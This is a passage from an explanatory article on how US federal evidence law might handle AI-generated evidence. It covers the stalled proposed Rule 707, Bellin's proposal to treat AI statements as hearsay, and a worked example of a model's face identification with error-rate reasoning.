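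The rule covers only evidence that would need an expert if it came from a person, so it might not apply to every report that such a model makes. Anyone can say that a man in a video is carrying a red bag, so a court could decide that the rule doesn't cover a model's report of the bag. Courts also often let non-experts who know a defendant identify him in footage. The committee cites facial recognition as an example of its concerns, so it evidently meant the rule to cover at least some identifications of faces, but it would be hard to decide which ordinary descriptions the rule covers.

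### Why the rule stalled

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Only three supported the published version without reservation, while 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought that "machine-generated" covered far too much. WLF (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, observed that, taken literally, the phrase includes a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, an association of trial lawyers, feared that the rule would make it harder to use location data and surveillance footage, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Proskauer, a law firm, also reports the opposite complaint, that the rule was too narrow because it covered only evidence that the party admitted came from AI. (The committee has a separate draft for suspected fakes, but only 15 of 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered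 such a challenge.)

Critics also disagreed about experts, with some worried about the cost of hiring them and others worried that a rule for evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties to do without one. Roth replied to the second group that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That seems to describe the gap correctly. The revised rule also makes it harder to go without an expert than the published version did.

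The Department of Justice argued that the problem hadn't yet appeared in court and that judges could already require an expert. Federal public defenders said that such evidence was already appearing in their cases. Their representative distinguished software that copies a phone's contents from an AI tool that infers relationships from them. The copy may need no expert, but an expert would normally make the inference. If the defenders are right, waiting harms defendants, though a badly drafted rule could burden thousands of cases that involve no AI judgment.

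On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment. It reported this to its parent body, the Standing Committee, for a meeting on 3 and 4 June, but did not ask it to approve anything. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that, even if the rule went ahead, it was now more than three years from taking effect.

The committee wanted technical experts and practising lawyers to examine the draft at its autumn meeting, and planned to consider there whether the rule was necessary at all. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) gives the planned date and place as 15 October in Boston. Rule 707 has not been adopted, and no record of a vote at the meeting seems to be public yet. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules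 project, and cites burdens on lawyers, slow rulemaking and trouble defining AI.

### Treating an AI statement as hearsay

In *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*, Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes another way to close the gap. Solum (2026) reprints the abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Bellin's example is a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. No current rule squarely prevents this testimony. If the officer said that a neighbour had reached the same conclusion, the hearsay rule would usually exclude it. Bellin would expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones a jury may hear.

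This has an advantage over Rule 707. The hearsay rule applies whether or not a statement requires expertise, so it would cover statements about the red bag as well as the face.

The strongest objection to treating machine reports as hearsay is that hearsay law is designed for speakers who could come to court, take an oath and face cross-examination. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't fit AI for this reason. Roth rejected a hearsay-style ban in 2017, partly on the same ground. Roth added that courts turned to machines to avoid human weaknesses, that the hearsay rule already excludes much relevant evidence, and that its exceptions rest largely on tradition rather than data.

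Bellin replies that the proposal wouldn't exclude all AI statements, because the exceptions would admit some of them. But exceptions designed for people may not separate reliable AI statements from unreliable ones. One exception admits a description of an event that someone gives while perceiving it or immediately afterwards, on the theory that the speaker has had no time to forget or make something up. A prosecutor could argue that a model's description of a video qualifies, since the model produces it within seconds of receiving the file. But speed doesn't prevent a model from mistaking a shadow for a gun. A more suitable exception admits statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, which low error rates could supply. A judge applying it would have to ask many of the same questions as under Rule 707.

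### One identification under each approach

Suppose a shop's camera records a robbery at night. An officer uploads the clip and a photograph of the defendant to a model and asks, "Is this our suspect?" The model outputs "Yes", with 95% confidence. The officer repeats the answer at trial but can't explain how the model works. The table shows how each approach would treat this testimony.

| Approach | What the judge would ask | What the defence could test |
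|---|---|---|
| Current federal rules | Is the output relevant, and is it what the officer says it is? | Mainly the officer's account of the files and the question |
| *Manson*, if courts extended it to models | Was the question suggestive, and do the signs of reliability outweigh that? | The wording, the quality of the clip and the stated confidence |
| Roth | Do the jurors have enough information to judge the model's credibility? | The model itself, with other photographs and wordings, and its earlier outputs |
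| Cheng and Nunn | Can the defence examine the process directly? | Error rates, records and the procedure the officer followed |
| Revised Rule 707 | Has the prosecution shown that the result is reliable, ordinarily through an expert? | The expert's explanation and the validation tests, usually before trial |
| Bellin | Does a hearsay exception apply? | Whether the exception fits and, if it does, whether the model has contradicted itself |

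Under the current rules, the defence could still ask the judge to exclude the answer as more prejudicial than useful. It could also demand that the jury see the clip, because federal rules generally require the original recording when a party wants to prove what the recording shows. The model's answer adds little if the jurors can see the robber's face clearly, but if the clip is too dark for them, the prosecution needs to show that the model can recognise faces in dark footage better than they can.

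A face-matching model's error rate helps a court weigh its report only if the rate comes from comparisons like the one in the case. Suppose a model is asked whether a robber filmed at night is the defendant. In night footage, it answers "yes" for 90% of pairs that show the same man and for 1% of pairs that show two men chosen at random. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, meaning a "yes" is 90 times as likely if the two men are the same person. But if the police arrested the defendant because he looked like the robber, the relevant error rate is the one for different men who look alike. If the model answers "yes" for 30% of those pairs, the ratio for this case is closer to 0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3.

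The defence could run that comparison itself if it had access to the model. It could replace the defendant's photograph with photographs of similar-looking men known to have been elsewhere, and ask both the officer's question and a neutral one. It would need the files, the full conversation, the settings and the same version of the model to repeat the officer's procedure exactly. The developer may have withdrawn that version by the time of the trial, which may be a year or more after the officer asked the question.
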